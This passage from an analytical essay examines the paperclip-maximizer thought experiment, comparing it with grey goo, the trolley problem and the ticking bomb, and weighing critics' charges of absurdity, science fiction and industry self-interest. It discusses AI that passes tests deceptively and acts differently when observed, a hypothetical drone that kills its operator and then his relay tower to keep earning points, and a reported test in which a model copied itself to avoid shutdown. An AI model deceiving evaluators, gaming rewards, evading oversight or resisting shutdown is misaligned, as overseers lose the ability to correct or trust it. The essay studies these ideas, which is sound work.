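In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a stronger argument against a sudden catastrophe. They thought the paperclip story misrepresents how organizations adopt technology. A system has to work well in less important decisions before a company lets it make important ones. They imagined a robot sent to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it took the order too literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put such a machine in charge of a factory.

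This is a good answer to stories about a machine that blunders, but it is weaker against a machine that understands its situation. Bostrom described an agent that cooperates with people only because cooperation serves its final goal. If it came to expect better results from destroying humanity, its behaviour would take "a sinister turn". Such an agent would pay for the paperclips, obey the traffic laws and pass every minor test because doing so served its goal, and it would later become dangerous for the same reason. Players of *Universal Paperclips* do much the same when they earn the overseers' trust before releasing the drones.

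If a system passes 1,000 tests without a failure, we can be 95 percent confident that it fails fewer than about 3 times in 1,000, provided that later uses resemble the tests. That condition doesn't hold for an agent that can tell a test from a real opportunity. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues cite earlier findings that leading models can reason about whether they are being tested and sometimes behave differently when they think they are.

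Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that models can deceive, but saw this as an engineering problem that developers can work on before and after release. Their argument can hold even if some tests are unreliable, as long as people give AI systems power slowly enough, and watch them closely enough, to catch a dangerous one while they can still stop it. How likely that is depends on how fast AI abilities grow and how cautious competing companies are willing to be.

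### What the story shows, assumes and hides

The story presents some parts of this argument much more fully than others.

| Premise | Its place in the story | What critics mainly dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence can go with almost any goal | Displayed: the machine is brilliant and its goal is absurd | Whether such a mind is a likely product of AI development |
| Very different goals call for the same means | Displayed for resources, but many retellings leave out resistance to shutdown | Whether agents would pursue these means to a catastrophic degree |
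| Training could produce a single open-ended goal | Assumed: the machine has the goal when the story begins | Whether real training produces goals like this |
| The machine gains decisive power before anyone corrects it | Hidden in a phrase such as "it turns the Earth into paperclips" | Whether people would notice and stop it in time |

The story best conveys the claims that its critics most readily accept. Pinker agrees that intelligence and goals are separate, and Thorstad agrees that power is useful for many purposes. Most of the disagreement is about how training shapes a system's goals and how people would lose control, and the story gives listeners no reason to believe the argument's premises about either. It also doesn't prompt them to ask how the machine would acquire its factories during the years when people could still switch it off.

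## What changes when the standard example is hypothetical

The paperclip maximizer is hypothetical, so people who tell the story have no real case to cite when a listener doubts it. Campaigners on other subjects usually have one. The missing-children campaign, for example, could cite the murder of Adam Walsh, which anyone in doubt could confirm with the police.

### Adam Walsh and the paperclip machine

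A real case like Adam's has an identifiable victim with a family. His father could testify to Congress, and listeners who knew nothing about kidnapping could grieve with him. In the paperclip example, the machine kills everyone, so the story singles out no individual victim, and it has no date, place or witnesses.

People can also check a real case. A reporter may find that a campaigner has exaggerated it or made it up, as Best found when he compared the claims about missing children with official records. A speaker who tells the paperclip story can't be embarrassed in this way, because she never said that it happened. But she also has no records of a real case to show a listener who thinks it could never happen.

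A writer who invents an example controls every detail, and so can isolate one cause. Real cases include awkward facts, such as a missing fifteen-year-old's fight with his stepfather. When Bostrom wrote about paperclips, he could leave out rival machines, greedy shareholders and other distractions. After a real accident, the manufacturer blames the operator, the operator blames the software, and both may be partly right. In the paperclip story, the makers mean well and the machine works perfectly, so only its goal can be at fault. A laboratory experiment also isolates a cause, but the experimenter can't decide the result in advance.

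We can't learn how often a harm occurs from either a real or a hypothetical example. But a murder proves that such a thing has happened at least once, and investigators can search the records for others. We would expect to have seen no paperclip disasters so far whether they were impossible or nobody had yet built a machine capable of one.

### What a thought experiment can establish

The philosopher of physics John Norton has argued since the early 1990s that thought experiments are arguments that start from an imagined situation and include picturesque details the conclusion doesn't need. One example is Galileo's case against the old belief that heavier bodies fall faster. If that belief were true, a light stone tied to a heavy one should hold it back, so the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy stone alone. But the pair weighs more than the heavy stone, so it should also fall faster.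 Galileo could therefore show that the belief contradicts itself without dropping anything.

On Norton's view, anyone can rewrite this as a list of premises and a conclusion, and the result is only as reliable as the premises and the steps between them. James Robert Brown, his main opponent, thinks a few of the best thought experiments give a direct insight into the laws of nature that no argument could replace. Nobody claims that the paperclip example gives that kind of insight, so Norton's account fits it well. Removing the wire and the factories leaves the four premises about goals, means, training and power.

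Facts can count against a hypothetical by showing that a premise is false, even though they can't show that the event didn't happen. Evidence that training never produces a single open-ended goal would damage the paperclip argument as badly as learning that a police report was false would damage an atrocity tale that relied on it.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett was more suspicious of the vivid details. He coined the term "intuition pump" in 1980, in a reply to John Searle's story of a man who knows no Chinese but answers messages in Chinese by following a rulebook. Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding. Dennett thought people found the story persuasive because they pictured a man with some slips of paper, when a program that could hold a conversation would be unimaginably large and complex. He invented many such stories himself, but he advised "turning the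 knobs", an idea he credited to the computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter, which means changing one detail at a time to see whether the verdict changes.

Because the paperclip machine is hypothetical, we can change its details to see which ones the disaster depends on. If its goal is to cure cancer instead, as in Russell's version, the disaster still follows, so the paperclips are incidental. If the machine sits in a workshop with one spool of wire and no connection to anything, it stops when the wire runs out. If it needs thirty years to gain control of its first factory, most listeners will expect somebody to notice. The story's force therefore depends heavily on the machine's speed and power, which the author sets very high from the start.

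### Yudkowsky's warning about fictional evidence

Yudkowsky himself has warned against reasoning from stories. LessWrong's *Generalization from fictional evidence* credits him with coining its title phrase in a 2003 talk, the same year as his first known message about paperclips. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky (2007) complained that more than half the time he brought up advanced AI, people immediately mentioned the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots.

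Yudkowsky complained that people who didn't believe the films still treated them as history from somewhere else. Someone who responds to a plan to build a clever AI by asking whether that led to nuclear war in *The Terminator* is reasoning as though the war had happened on another planet. He had caught himself doing the same thing. In an argument about brain implants, somebody cited a Vernor Vinge character who had implants but didn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky objected that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realized that he was defending the abilities of a fictional person.

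A storyteller also has to choose one version of events, while a forecaster can say that she doesn't know or give probabilities for several outcomes. Each detail the storyteller adds makes the story easier to picture but less likely to come true. If a plot depends on ten independent details, each 80 percent likely, the chance that all ten are right is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent.

Yudkowsky thought the greater harm came from taking the question from a film. In his terms, a scenario as specific as *The Matrix* is a 100-bit proposition, one possibility among about 2¹⁰⁰, so a person needs a great deal of evidence before it is even worth discussing. Somebody who opens with "Will it be like *The Matrix*?" has skipped nearly all the work of gathering that evidence. The film also leads people to picture a war between robots and humans, so the conversation turns to who will win.

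The warning can also apply to the paperclip maximizer. Scriptwriters choose events that will entertain an audience, whereas Bostrom and Yudkowsky chose theirs to illustrate a claim that readers could examine separately. But this difference depends on how people use the story, and a listener may not preserve it. Someone who objects to a new AI system by citing the paperclip maximizer as if it had really happened makes the same mistake as someone who cites *The Terminator*. A speaker who opens with paperclips also decides which question the audience will consider, even if her choice is better than Hollywood's.

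### Grey goo

Other fields have used a hypothetical as their standard example for longer. The example most like the paperclip maximizer comes from nanotechnology, a word that the American engineer K. Eric Drexler introduced to the public in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He meant machines that would assemble products atom by atom. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) recalled that he had sketched a worst case because he feared readers would be so taken with the benefits, such as a cure for cancer, that they would ignore the dangers.

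In it, somebody builds a microscopic machine that can make copies of itself from ordinary matter. Drexler's book supposed that each copy takes 1,000 seconds. Ten hours contain 36 such periods, so by then a single machine has become

2³⁶ ≈ 69 billion machines.

In *Engines of Creation*, Eric Drexler wrote that self-replicating machines would outweigh the Earth in less than two days if they hadn't run out of raw material long before. He also imagined tough artificial bacteria that spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". This scenario became known as grey goo.

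The scenario showed very clearly that a process that doubles can outrun any response, even when no one intends harm and the first machine is too small to see. Robert Freitas, another nanotechnology researcher, then treated it as an argument and examined its premises. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (2000), he asked how fast such machines could consume the living world, given that taking matter apart and rebuilding it uses energy and gives off heat. He estimated that machines slow enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C would need roughly 20 months to finish. Faster ones would run hotter, and people could detect them sooner. That is still a catastrophe, but 20 months leaves time to respond, unlike "a matter of days".

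The public mostly heard about grey goo without the calculations. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, cited it in *Wired* in 2000 when he urged scientists to give up some lines of research. Two years later Michael Crichton published *Prey*, a novel in which, as University of Toronto Magazine describes it, swarms of tiny flying robots infect people and melt them. Some people wanted to ban nanotechnology research altogether. Project Syndicate's *It's a Smaller World* opposed a ban and called grey goo "a purely imaginary danger", because nobody knew how to build the machines and they would soon run out of raw material anyway. It added that no government-funded research was aimed at building them.

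In June 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, published "Safe Exponential Manufacturing". They argued that factories with nanoscale parts could make products more simply and efficiently if the parts did not copy themselves, so nobody would have a reason to take on the difficult engineering that a runaway replicator requires. They didn't say such a machine was impossible. Drexler now called grey goo an "obsolete distraction" and said the main danger was how people would choose to use powerful technology when companies and countries were competing.

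He also blamed the image for damaging his field. Scientists doing unrelated work under the name of nanotechnology did not want to be associated with the goo, and some even denied that the machines he had described were possible. If he could go back, he would still discuss the risks, but under a duller name, such as "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication". He would also tell people to picture a desktop factory with a fan and small rubber feet.

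Drexler gave up this example after 18 years, but he couldn't stop other people from using it. Newspapers garbled even his retraction. He complained that the *Sydney Morning Herald* had him saying there was nothing to fear from nanotechnology and then, two sentences later, warning that people might use it to make powerful weapons.

Some of Drexler's allies doubted his reasons. *On the need for self-replicating nanotech assemblers*, a blog post by one of his colleagues at the Foresight Nanotech Institute, describes a dinner with the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil suspected that the move away from self-copying machines was largely political, and thought people would still need them as a defence against malicious ones. Drexler did have an interest in calming the public, but that doesn't make his engineering argument wrong. The argument covers only accidents, though, because someone might want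 a machine that eats forests as a weapon, even if manufacturers have no use for one.

### The trolley problem and driverless cars

The philosopher Philippa Foot devised the trolley problem in 1967 to study when a person may cause one death to prevent several. In her example, the driver of a runaway tram can stay on a track where five men are working or steer onto another where there is only one. In the 2010s people applied the problem to a driverless car with failed brakes, and for many people this was the main ethical question about such cars.

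The largest study of the self-driving car dilemma began in June 2016, when researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched an online game called the Moral Machine. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) reported the results in *The Moral Machine experiment*. In one dilemma, a car that stays on course will kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it will kill its three passengers: a man, a woman and a boy. In each session, players saw 13 dilemmas and clicked on the outcome they preferred in each.

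The game varied nine factors: species, number, age, sex, fitness, social status, whether pedestrians were crossing legally, whether the victims were inside the car, and whether the car had to swerve to spare them. Each session included one purely random dilemma, and the game drew the rest from about 26 million combinations. It collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories, over a period that Inside Science gives as 18 months.

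Players most strongly favoured people over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The probability that they would spare a young character was 0.49 higher than for an older one, or about 74.5 percent against 25.5 percent when those were the only two choices. The preference for the young was weaker in a group of mostly Asian and Islamic countries and stronger in a group that included Latin America. The players chose to take part, so the sample doesn't represent the population of any country.

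The trolley problem did clarify that a company can decide years ahead how its cars should behave, whereas a human driver reacts by reflex, and that the rest of us may want a say in the company's decision. The study also found a conflict between public opinion and official policy. A German ethics commission's 2017 guidelines prohibit distinguishing between victims by personal features such as age, but most players did so.

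Engineers complained that the example drew attention to a choice their cars hardly ever face. Andrew Chatham, a principal engineer on Google's self-driving car project, told the *Guardian* in 2016 that the project had never encountered such a dilemma. If a car got into one, he said, it had probably made a mistake a few seconds earlier, so anyone who wanted to save lives should try to prevent that mistake. He added that the right response would nearly always be to brake.

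A real death supports him. In March 2018 one of Uber's test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. It kept changing its classification of her, between a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, and its designers had made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The human safety driver was looking at her phone. At about 19 metres a second, the car had over 100 metres in which to stop. With hard braking of 7 metres per second squared it needed

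19² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 26 metres.

When Herzberg was killed, nobody had to choose between two groups of victims. If her death is the standard example, the problem is the car's faulty perception and the company's lax supervision, and the remedy is to test the cars properly before they go on public roads. The trolley problem excludes such failures from the start. In the Moral Machine, the car always identified children correctly and predicted with certainty who would die. Awad and colleagues acknowledged that these assumptions were technologically unrealistic and said they needed them to keep the study manageable.

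They also conceded that no one knew how often real dilemmas would arise, but they argued that society should settle the rules beforehand, however rare the dilemmas were. That is reasonable, since a company should have a rule even for rare dilemmas, but their rarity does affect how much of the debate the rule deserves.

Some of the researchers later changed the example instead of giving it up. In 2019 Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan, who had all worked on the Moral Machine, wrote for engineers about a "statistical trolley problem". A car that leaves more room for a cyclist on one side has to drive closer to a lorry on the other. This hardly matters on a single trip, but over millions of trips it shifts deaths from one group of road users to another. Engineers have to deal with this version every day. It doesn't require failed brakes or certainty about who will die, and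 it is much harder to turn into a game.

### The ticking bomb

In one hypothetical case, the police have caught a terrorist who has hidden a bomb in a city. It will go off within hours and kill thousands of people, and he won't say where it is. May they torture him? The political theorist Jamie Mayerfeld observes that people who reject an absolute ban on torture invariably appeal to this scenario. The Prindle Institute (2022), an ethics centre, notes that the former British prime ministers Boris Johnson and Theresa May and two cabinet ministers all used it in evidence to a parliamentary committee.

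Defenders of the hypothetical torture case value it as a test of principle. The National Interest's *Is Torture Always Morally Wrong?* calls it "a necessary component of any serious debate over torture" and accuses absolutists of refusing to think about the consequences of their position. The scenario does clarify that position. Someone who says "never" should be able to say whether she would let the city burn, and because the example stipulates that the police have the right man, she can't avoid the question by doubting it.

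Henry Shue, an American philosopher, accepted in 1978 that torture might be permissible in a case exactly like this one. But he doubted that we could learn anything from it about real cases, and remarked that artificial cases make bad ethics. His 2006 essay "Torture in Dreamland" explains why. The scenario adds features that real cases lack, since the police have the right man and he tells the truth promptly. It also leaves out the training that torture requires. An untrained policeman can't torture effectively on the spur of the moment, so a state that wants to be ready for the one justified case has to train torturers and keep them in practice, and in the meantime they will be used in other cases.

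David Luban, a legal philosopher at Georgetown University, was harsher in *Liberalism, Torture, and the Ticking Bomb* (2005), writing that ticking-bomb stories rest on assumptions that "amount to intellectual fraud". The stories stipulate that the officials know there is a bomb, that the prisoner planted it and that torture will make him talk, whereas real officials have only suspicions.

A calculation shows how much the stipulation contributes. Suppose officials are 80 percent sure that there is a bomb. If there is one, they are 70 percent sure that their prisoner belongs to the plot, and if he does, 60 percent sure that he knows where it is. If he knows, there is a 30 percent chance that torture will get the truth out of him in time. The chance that torturing him saves the city is

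0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.3 ≈ 0.10.

The chance that he has nothing to tell them is 1 − (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6), or about 66 percent. Someone who would torture a guilty man to be certain of saving thousands may well refuse to torture a man who probably knows nothing for a one-in-ten chance of saving them. The scenario replaces all four numbers with 1, so the second case never comes up. A consequentialist could reply that a tenth of several thousand lives is still several hundred. That is a serious argument, but he would have to make it openly and accept that it permits torturing many innocent people.

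In *Hypothetical Torture in the "War on Terrorism"*, Kim Lane Scheppele, a sociologist of law, described how the concession itself also does damage. Once a person agrees that torture would be right in the imagined case, she has admitted that it is sometimes legitimate. The argument then moves on to how serious a threat has to be, and in a war on terrorism somebody can always describe one that is serious enough.

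The television series *24*, whose hero Jack Bauer tortures suspects against a running clock, helped keep the scenario alive by bringing it to millions of viewers. In June 2007 the US Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia told a legal conference in Ottawa that Bauer had saved Los Angeles, and asked whether any jury would convict him. Yudkowsky's essay, published four months later, doesn't mention Scalia's remarks, but they are a very clear example of what he was warning about.

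By 2006 Shue had withdrawn his concession and supported a ban on torture without exceptions. Politicians who used the scenario to defend torture did not have his reasons to drop it, and the British ministers were still using it years after Luban and Shue had explained its flaws. Unlike Drexler's grey goo, the scenario had no author who could disown it.

### The drone that killed nobody

In May 2023 a hypothetical about AI was mistaken for a real event for a few days. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, had spoken at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference on air combat, held in London on 23 and 24 May. *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit* (Robinson and Bridgewater, 2023), a report for the society, included his talk.

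According to their report, Hamilton described a simulated test in which an AI-enabled drone had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites. It earned points for each site, but a human operator had the final say and sometimes told it to hold fire. The drone recognized that the operator was keeping it from earning points, so it killed him. The trainers then taught it that it would lose points for killing the operator, so it destroyed the communication tower he used to send his orders.

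The story spread on 1 June. Defence Connect's *Skynet goes rogue*, named after the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films, described the simulation as a test whose details had come out at the conference. A news story in DP Tribune also presented it as fact. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) quoted the passage on his blog that day and later added a note that the simulation had turned out to be a thought experiment.

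By then Hamilton had told the society that he "mis-spoke". He said the idea was a thought experiment from outside the military, and that the Air Force had never run it and wouldn't need to in order to see that the outcome was plausible. Daily Kos' *AI Drone Operator Frags Its Commanding Officer* reproduces part of the society's correction, in which he says that the Air Force has not tested any weaponized AI in this way, "real or simulated". He maintained that the example still illustrated a real difficulty.

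The story's argument is sound enough, and anyone can check it with made-up numbers. Suppose there are ten missile sites worth 10 points each, and the operator will forbid three of the strikes.

| What the drone does | Points for sites | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the operator | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Kills the operator, before the trainers add a penalty | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Kills the operator, with a penalty of 50 | 100 | −50 | 50 |
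| Destroys the tower, with the same penalty | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Hamilton's story follows the same reasoning as Soares's example of the broom and Mickey's axe. Writers on AI had published that reasoning for years without any newspaper treating it as news, but in Hamilton's version an official seemed to be reporting something that had happened. The episode suggests how much reporters wanted a real case, although we can't tell from a single story whether they were drawn to that or to a colonel, a killer drone and a ready-made comparison with *The Terminator*.

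They also had a good reason to want a real test. The table shows which behaviour scores highest, but it doesn't show that a drone would learn it. A drone that learns by trial and error in a simulator can only discover that killing the operator earns more points if the programmers have included an operator, made it possible to kill him, and let the drone keep collecting points after he dies. A real test would have revealed whether anybody builds simulators like that and how often the drone killed the operator. Hamilton was right that nobody needs an experiment to see that the outcome is plausible, but he could show only that it was plausible, and for a day or so the press believed it had actually happened in a test.

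## The charge that the examples are fanciful, and the replies

Pinker, Thorstad and others dispute particular premises of the paperclip argument. Other critics dismiss the story because they find it ridiculous, consider it science fiction, think it reveals more about the people who tell it than about machines, or suspect that AI companies profit from it. The argument could still be sound even if these critics are right on every point.

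### The comedy of paperclips

Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer and essayist, made a well-known comic attack on the idea in *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*, a talk he gave at a conference in Zagreb on 29 October 2016. He imagined a team building a robot that tells jokes. The robot is barely funny at first, but it improves until the designers start taking its advice, and then it spends a weekend rewriting itself. On Monday it tells the team a joke and they die laughing, as does everyone else who talks to it. A few people manage to send messages begging it to stop, and it explains that it doesn't care whether they live or die because its goal is just to be funny. It then builds spaceships to look for other species to amuse.

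Cegłowski said he was telling this caricature of a robot comedian to "vaccinate" his listeners against Bostrom's argument. A parody can refute an argument if it uses the same premises to reach a plainly false conclusion. This one keeps the harmless goal, the self-improvement and the indifference to people. But much of its absurdity comes from the idea that a joke can kill, which Bostrom's argument doesn't require. If the robot developed drugs and tested them on everybody, the reasoning would be the same, but the story wouldn't be funny. It remains doubtful that a machine could go from telling good jokes to conquering the galaxy in a weekend. That objection is to a premise about speed, and it can be made without the parody.

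He also joked that a real paperclip maximizer would probably spend its time writing poems about paperclips or quarrelling on a paperclip forum. He was arguing that complex minds are likely to have complex motives, which is an objection to the orthogonality thesis, or at least to its relevance. But the machine he described "becomes sentient" and kills people for the iron in their blood. Neither detail is in Bostrom's 2003 passage, and both make the story easier to laugh at.

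O'Connell (2026), in *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us*, called the thought experiment "deliberately absurd". Anthropic owed him several thousand dollars from a copyright settlement, and he joked that the company might end all life on Earth to avoid paying. Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* assured readers that Autocorrect would not exterminate humanity and that Claude would not tell their refrigerators to eat them. Defector's joke is about products people already use, whereas the warnings are mostly about systems companies are still trying to build.

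People who defend the paperclip example say its silliness is deliberate. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips has no grudge against anyone and nothing to gain from cruelty, so the listener has to look for another explanation of the disaster. The LessWrong Wiki concludes that an AI nobody has specifically made benevolent would be almost as dangerous as a malevolent one. The entry also admits that the machine's behaviour may look more like "super-stupidity" than superintelligence. It would be stupid for a human, because it sacrifices life, love and variety. But a reader who thinks any intelligent being would value those things is assuming that human values are the default, and the example's strangeness exposes that assumption.

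The entry also includes more serious goals. A machine with the goal of eliminating cancer could succeed by vaporizing everyone, and one with the goal of proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, might turn all available matter into computers. Fewer people would laugh at the cancer example, but they might argue about medicine instead of the intended point, that a powerful machine could do harm in pursuit of almost any goal.

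This is a good defence of the paperclip as a teaching device, but it only works if the listener stays for the explanation. Somebody who has heard one sentence about an AI that kills people to make paperclips may never learn why the example uses such a trivial goal.

### The charge of science fiction

In September 2026 the cybersecurity researcher Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade told the Associated Press that doomsday arguments about AI were "sci-fi" and attractive to "a certain childish style of thinking". ABC News, which ran the story, identified him as a researcher at the firm SentinelOne and a member of OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council. He was dismissing such arguments in general, and the article also covered engineered diseases and nuclear war. He added that they "don't really hold water", which is a separate claim that needs its own reasons. Novelists wrote about trips to the Moon long before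 engineers made them possible, but they have also written about travel back in time, so an idea's appearance in science fiction is little evidence of whether it will happen.

Cegłowski complained instead that people in Silicon Valley had absorbed bad science fiction, and he recommended better science fiction by Stanisław Lem and the Strugatsky brothers. They had lived through war and totalitarian rule, he said, and understood the limits of utopian thinking. He evidently believed that stories affect what engineers build, which is a reason to choose them carefully.

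Several reviewers criticised the parables and other examples in Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. The book opens every chapter with a parable, and its middle section follows an imaginary company, Galvanic, whose AI, Sable, wipes out humanity with an engineered cancer. James Ball (2025), in *The end is nigh*, a review for the *Spectator*, compared the parables to "a school play about road safety" and called the book partly "third-rate sci-fi". Grace Byron wrote in the *Washington Post* that the parables "sometimes read like gibberish", according to the extract in Book Marks' *5 Reviews You Need to Read This Week* (2025). She found the "absurdist fables too plentiful". Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible*, complained of examples "that don't quite make sense". Changing Lanes' *Book Review* opened with its own parable in response.

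One of the parables imagines gods playing a game in which each sponsors a kind of living thing. Two million years ago, the god of the apes announces that he has nearly won. The others can't see how, since his creatures have no claws, armour or poison. He says their brains will take them to the Moon. The redwood god objects that he can't see where in the apes' metabolism the rocket fuel gets made. In another, Aztecs wait confidently for the Spanish, unaware that guns exist. A third uses alien birds discussing how many stones belong in a nest to show that an intelligent being might have values unlike ours.

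The book also has a series of stories about Mink, a chatbot whose makers train it to keep users chatting. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who takes the danger seriously, summarized them in Astral Codex Ten's *Book review*. In each story, the training has gone wrong in a slightly stranger way than in the one before.

| What goes wrong | What Mink does once it is superintelligent |
|---|---|
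| Nothing beyond the flawed goal | Keeps people in cages and forces them to chat with delight all day |
| "One minor complication" | Prefers artificial partners, so it kills everyone and talks to AIs it has built |
| "One modest complication" | Finds that odd strings of text set off its engagement detector better than conversation does, and has its AIs send them forever |
| "One big complication" | Prefers angry partners to happy ones, for no reason anyone could have predicted |

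Yudkowsky and Soares call the first version a toy example and expect real training to produce many such complications. The later versions are closer to the squiggle maximizer and better illustrate how a system might acquire a goal that nobody chose. They also sound sillier, so making the example more faithful to inner misalignment exposes it to more ridicule.

James Ball made two criticisms that go beyond taste. He noticed that the book's stories repeatedly show sceptics scoffing at a wiser, more alarmed character shortly before dying horribly. An author who writes both sides of an argument can always arrange this, so the sceptics' deaths are no evidence against scepticism. Ball's second criticism would apply even if the book had no parables. He thought the book skipped an essential step by not showing how today's AI would lead to such a powerful system or why safeguards must fail.

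Other reviewers did not treat the style as the issue. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* said that the only question that matters about such a book is whether its claim is correct. David Shariatmadari (2025), in a *Guardian* review of *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies*, recalled that Yudkowsky had once predicted that nanotechnology would destroy humanity by 2010, but pointed out that a person can be overconfident, inconsistent and "a serial doom-monger, and still be right".

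Critics have extended the charge of fiction to laboratory work. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) examines a story that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told an audience, about an AI that copied itself to another server because it didn't want researchers to shut it down. In the transcripts from the testing group Apollo Research, a human had told the chatbot to achieve its goal "at all cost" and said that nothing else mattered. The article likens the experiment to an improvised scene. This is a fair correction to Hinton, since the researchers told the chatbot to put its goal above everything else. But in the popular version of the paperclip story, the machine also gets its goal from a human instruction. The transcripts provide some evidence about how a model behaves under such an instruction, but very little about whether it would develop such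 a goal by itself.

### What the story is supposed to reveal about its tellers

Cegłowski distinguished two ways to judge an argument that is both strange and persuasive. You can take the inside view and examine the argument on its merits, or take the outside view and consider who is making it and what surrounds it. He imagined people in robes coming to your door to announce that a UFO will arrive in two years. After an hour you can't find a flaw in their case, but they live in a remote compound and speak in unison, so you conclude from experience that they belong to a cult.

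He had reason to distrust his own judgment. Years earlier, he would drive home through the Vermont woods listening to a late-night radio show about conspiracies, and he sometimes pulled over under a streetlight, convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. He also cited an essay in which Alexander described finding one crackpot history after another convincing. Because the histories contradicted one another, Alexander concluded that he was too easily persuaded.

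A calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that 1 in 100 alarming claims is true, and that clever advocates can convince a certain listener of 90 percent of the true ones and 60 percent of the false ones. If he comes away convinced, the chance that the claim is true is

(0.01 × 0.9) ÷ (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.6) ≈ 0.015.

An evening of brilliant argument should therefore raise his estimate only from 1 percent to about 1.5 percent. That is a good reason not to reorganize his life, but if an engineer gave a bridge a 1.5 percent chance of collapsing, he would want it inspected. To inspect the argument, he has to return to the inside view.

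Cegłowski thought that fear of AI looked like a religion from the outside. It let committed atheists imagine building a god, and it included immortality, urgency and a need for money. He called it "Religion 2.0". He compared believers in Silicon Valley to nine-year-olds who play with flashlights in a backyard tent and mistake their own shadows for a monster. His talk still circulates, and in June 2026 Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) presented it as a case against the paperclip scenario.

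O'Connell was also fascinated by the story as an example of how rationalism, taken to extremes, could become "a kind of madness". According to the summary of Erik Larson's essay *Will AI really turn us into paperclips?* (Engelsberg Ideas, 7 October 2026), such thought experiments reveal less about AI than about "our own intuitions and fears".

Larson doesn't object to thought experiments in general. He begins with the philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, who in 1714 imagined enlarging a thinking machine until people could walk around inside it, as they could in a mill. They would see parts pushing other parts, but nothing that explained a perception. Larson also recalls that Einstein, at sixteen, wondered what the world would look like if he ran alongside a beam of light, a question that gradually led to special relativity. Physicists accepted relativity because its predictions matched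 their measurements. Studying Einstein's psychology would not have helped them decide whether to accept it, though his daydream no doubt revealed something about him.

Psychology can also explain disbelief. In his review of the 2025 book, Alexander suggested that people dismiss the danger because it would change everything if it were real, it isn't obviously real, and changing everything would be inconvenient. He admitted that he treats warnings about falling sperm counts the same way. He thought this habit had often kept the world from overreacting. Fear of overpopulation led to the forced sterilization of millions of people. But the same habit left the United States unprepared for COVID. Alexander added that a sceptic could attribute his own concern about AI to his having learned about it in his twenties, when everybody needs a crusade.

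Even if one side needs a crusade and the other wants to avoid inconvenience, we can't infer from those motives how a powerful AI system would behave. In January 2017 MIRI published Matthew Gray's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*, which dealt with his inside arguments in detail before turning to how people conduct such debates. In a LessWrong discussion headed *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, one contributor complained that Cegłowski mostly compared concern about AI to other things and then pointed out that those things weren't worrying. That is true of the religion and the tent, but the talk also contains eleven substantive arguments. One of them disputes the premise that intelligence brings power, on the grounds that Stephen Hawking, for all his brilliance, could not have talked his cat into a carrier. Calling the talk mockery doesn't answer that argument.

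### The companies' interest in frightening people

Guerrero-Saade's third complaint, after science fiction and childishness, was that doomsday arguments tempt the leading AI companies because they help with recruitment. Other writers thought the companies wanted money. Kat Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, described a "billionaire campaign to profit from your panic". O'Connell explained that such a campaign could work because investors may conclude that a product powerful enough to wipe out humanity in the wrong hands could also make them extremely rich.

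Defector's article suggested a subtler motive. People inside the industry want the public to accept AI as inevitable, and discussing how to build it safely takes the place of discussing whether to build it. Philip Ball similarly argued in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (*Prospect*, October 2026) that the industry had set the terms of the debate, with the help of a long tradition of stories about intelligent machines.

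This does not explain where the paperclip story came from, because Bostrom and Yudkowsky were writing about paperclips in 2003, twelve years before OpenAI was founded and eighteen before Anthropic. The story may still have helped the companies later. James Ball reports that Yudkowsky helped introduce the founders of DeepMind to their first funder, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, credited him with a critical influence on the decision to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky's organization now wants a ban on research into more capable AI, which an advertiser of AI would be unlikely to demand.

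When Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he anticipated the accusation by writing "This is not a marketing stunt" in a post that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduced. He wrote that executives and senior researchers tone their fears down for the press and express them more strongly in private. His resignation makes it less likely that he was advertising, but he can't vouch for colleagues who stayed. Defector's writer wondered how frightened they can be if they keep building what they fear.

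The companies' interests are a good reason to seek evidence about AI from people who have no stake in it, but they give little reason to conclude that there is no danger. A firm that sells flood insurance profits when people are afraid of the river, but the river may still be rising, so the sensible response is to check a gauge that the insurer doesn't own.

### Other examples, detailed scenarios and plain arguments

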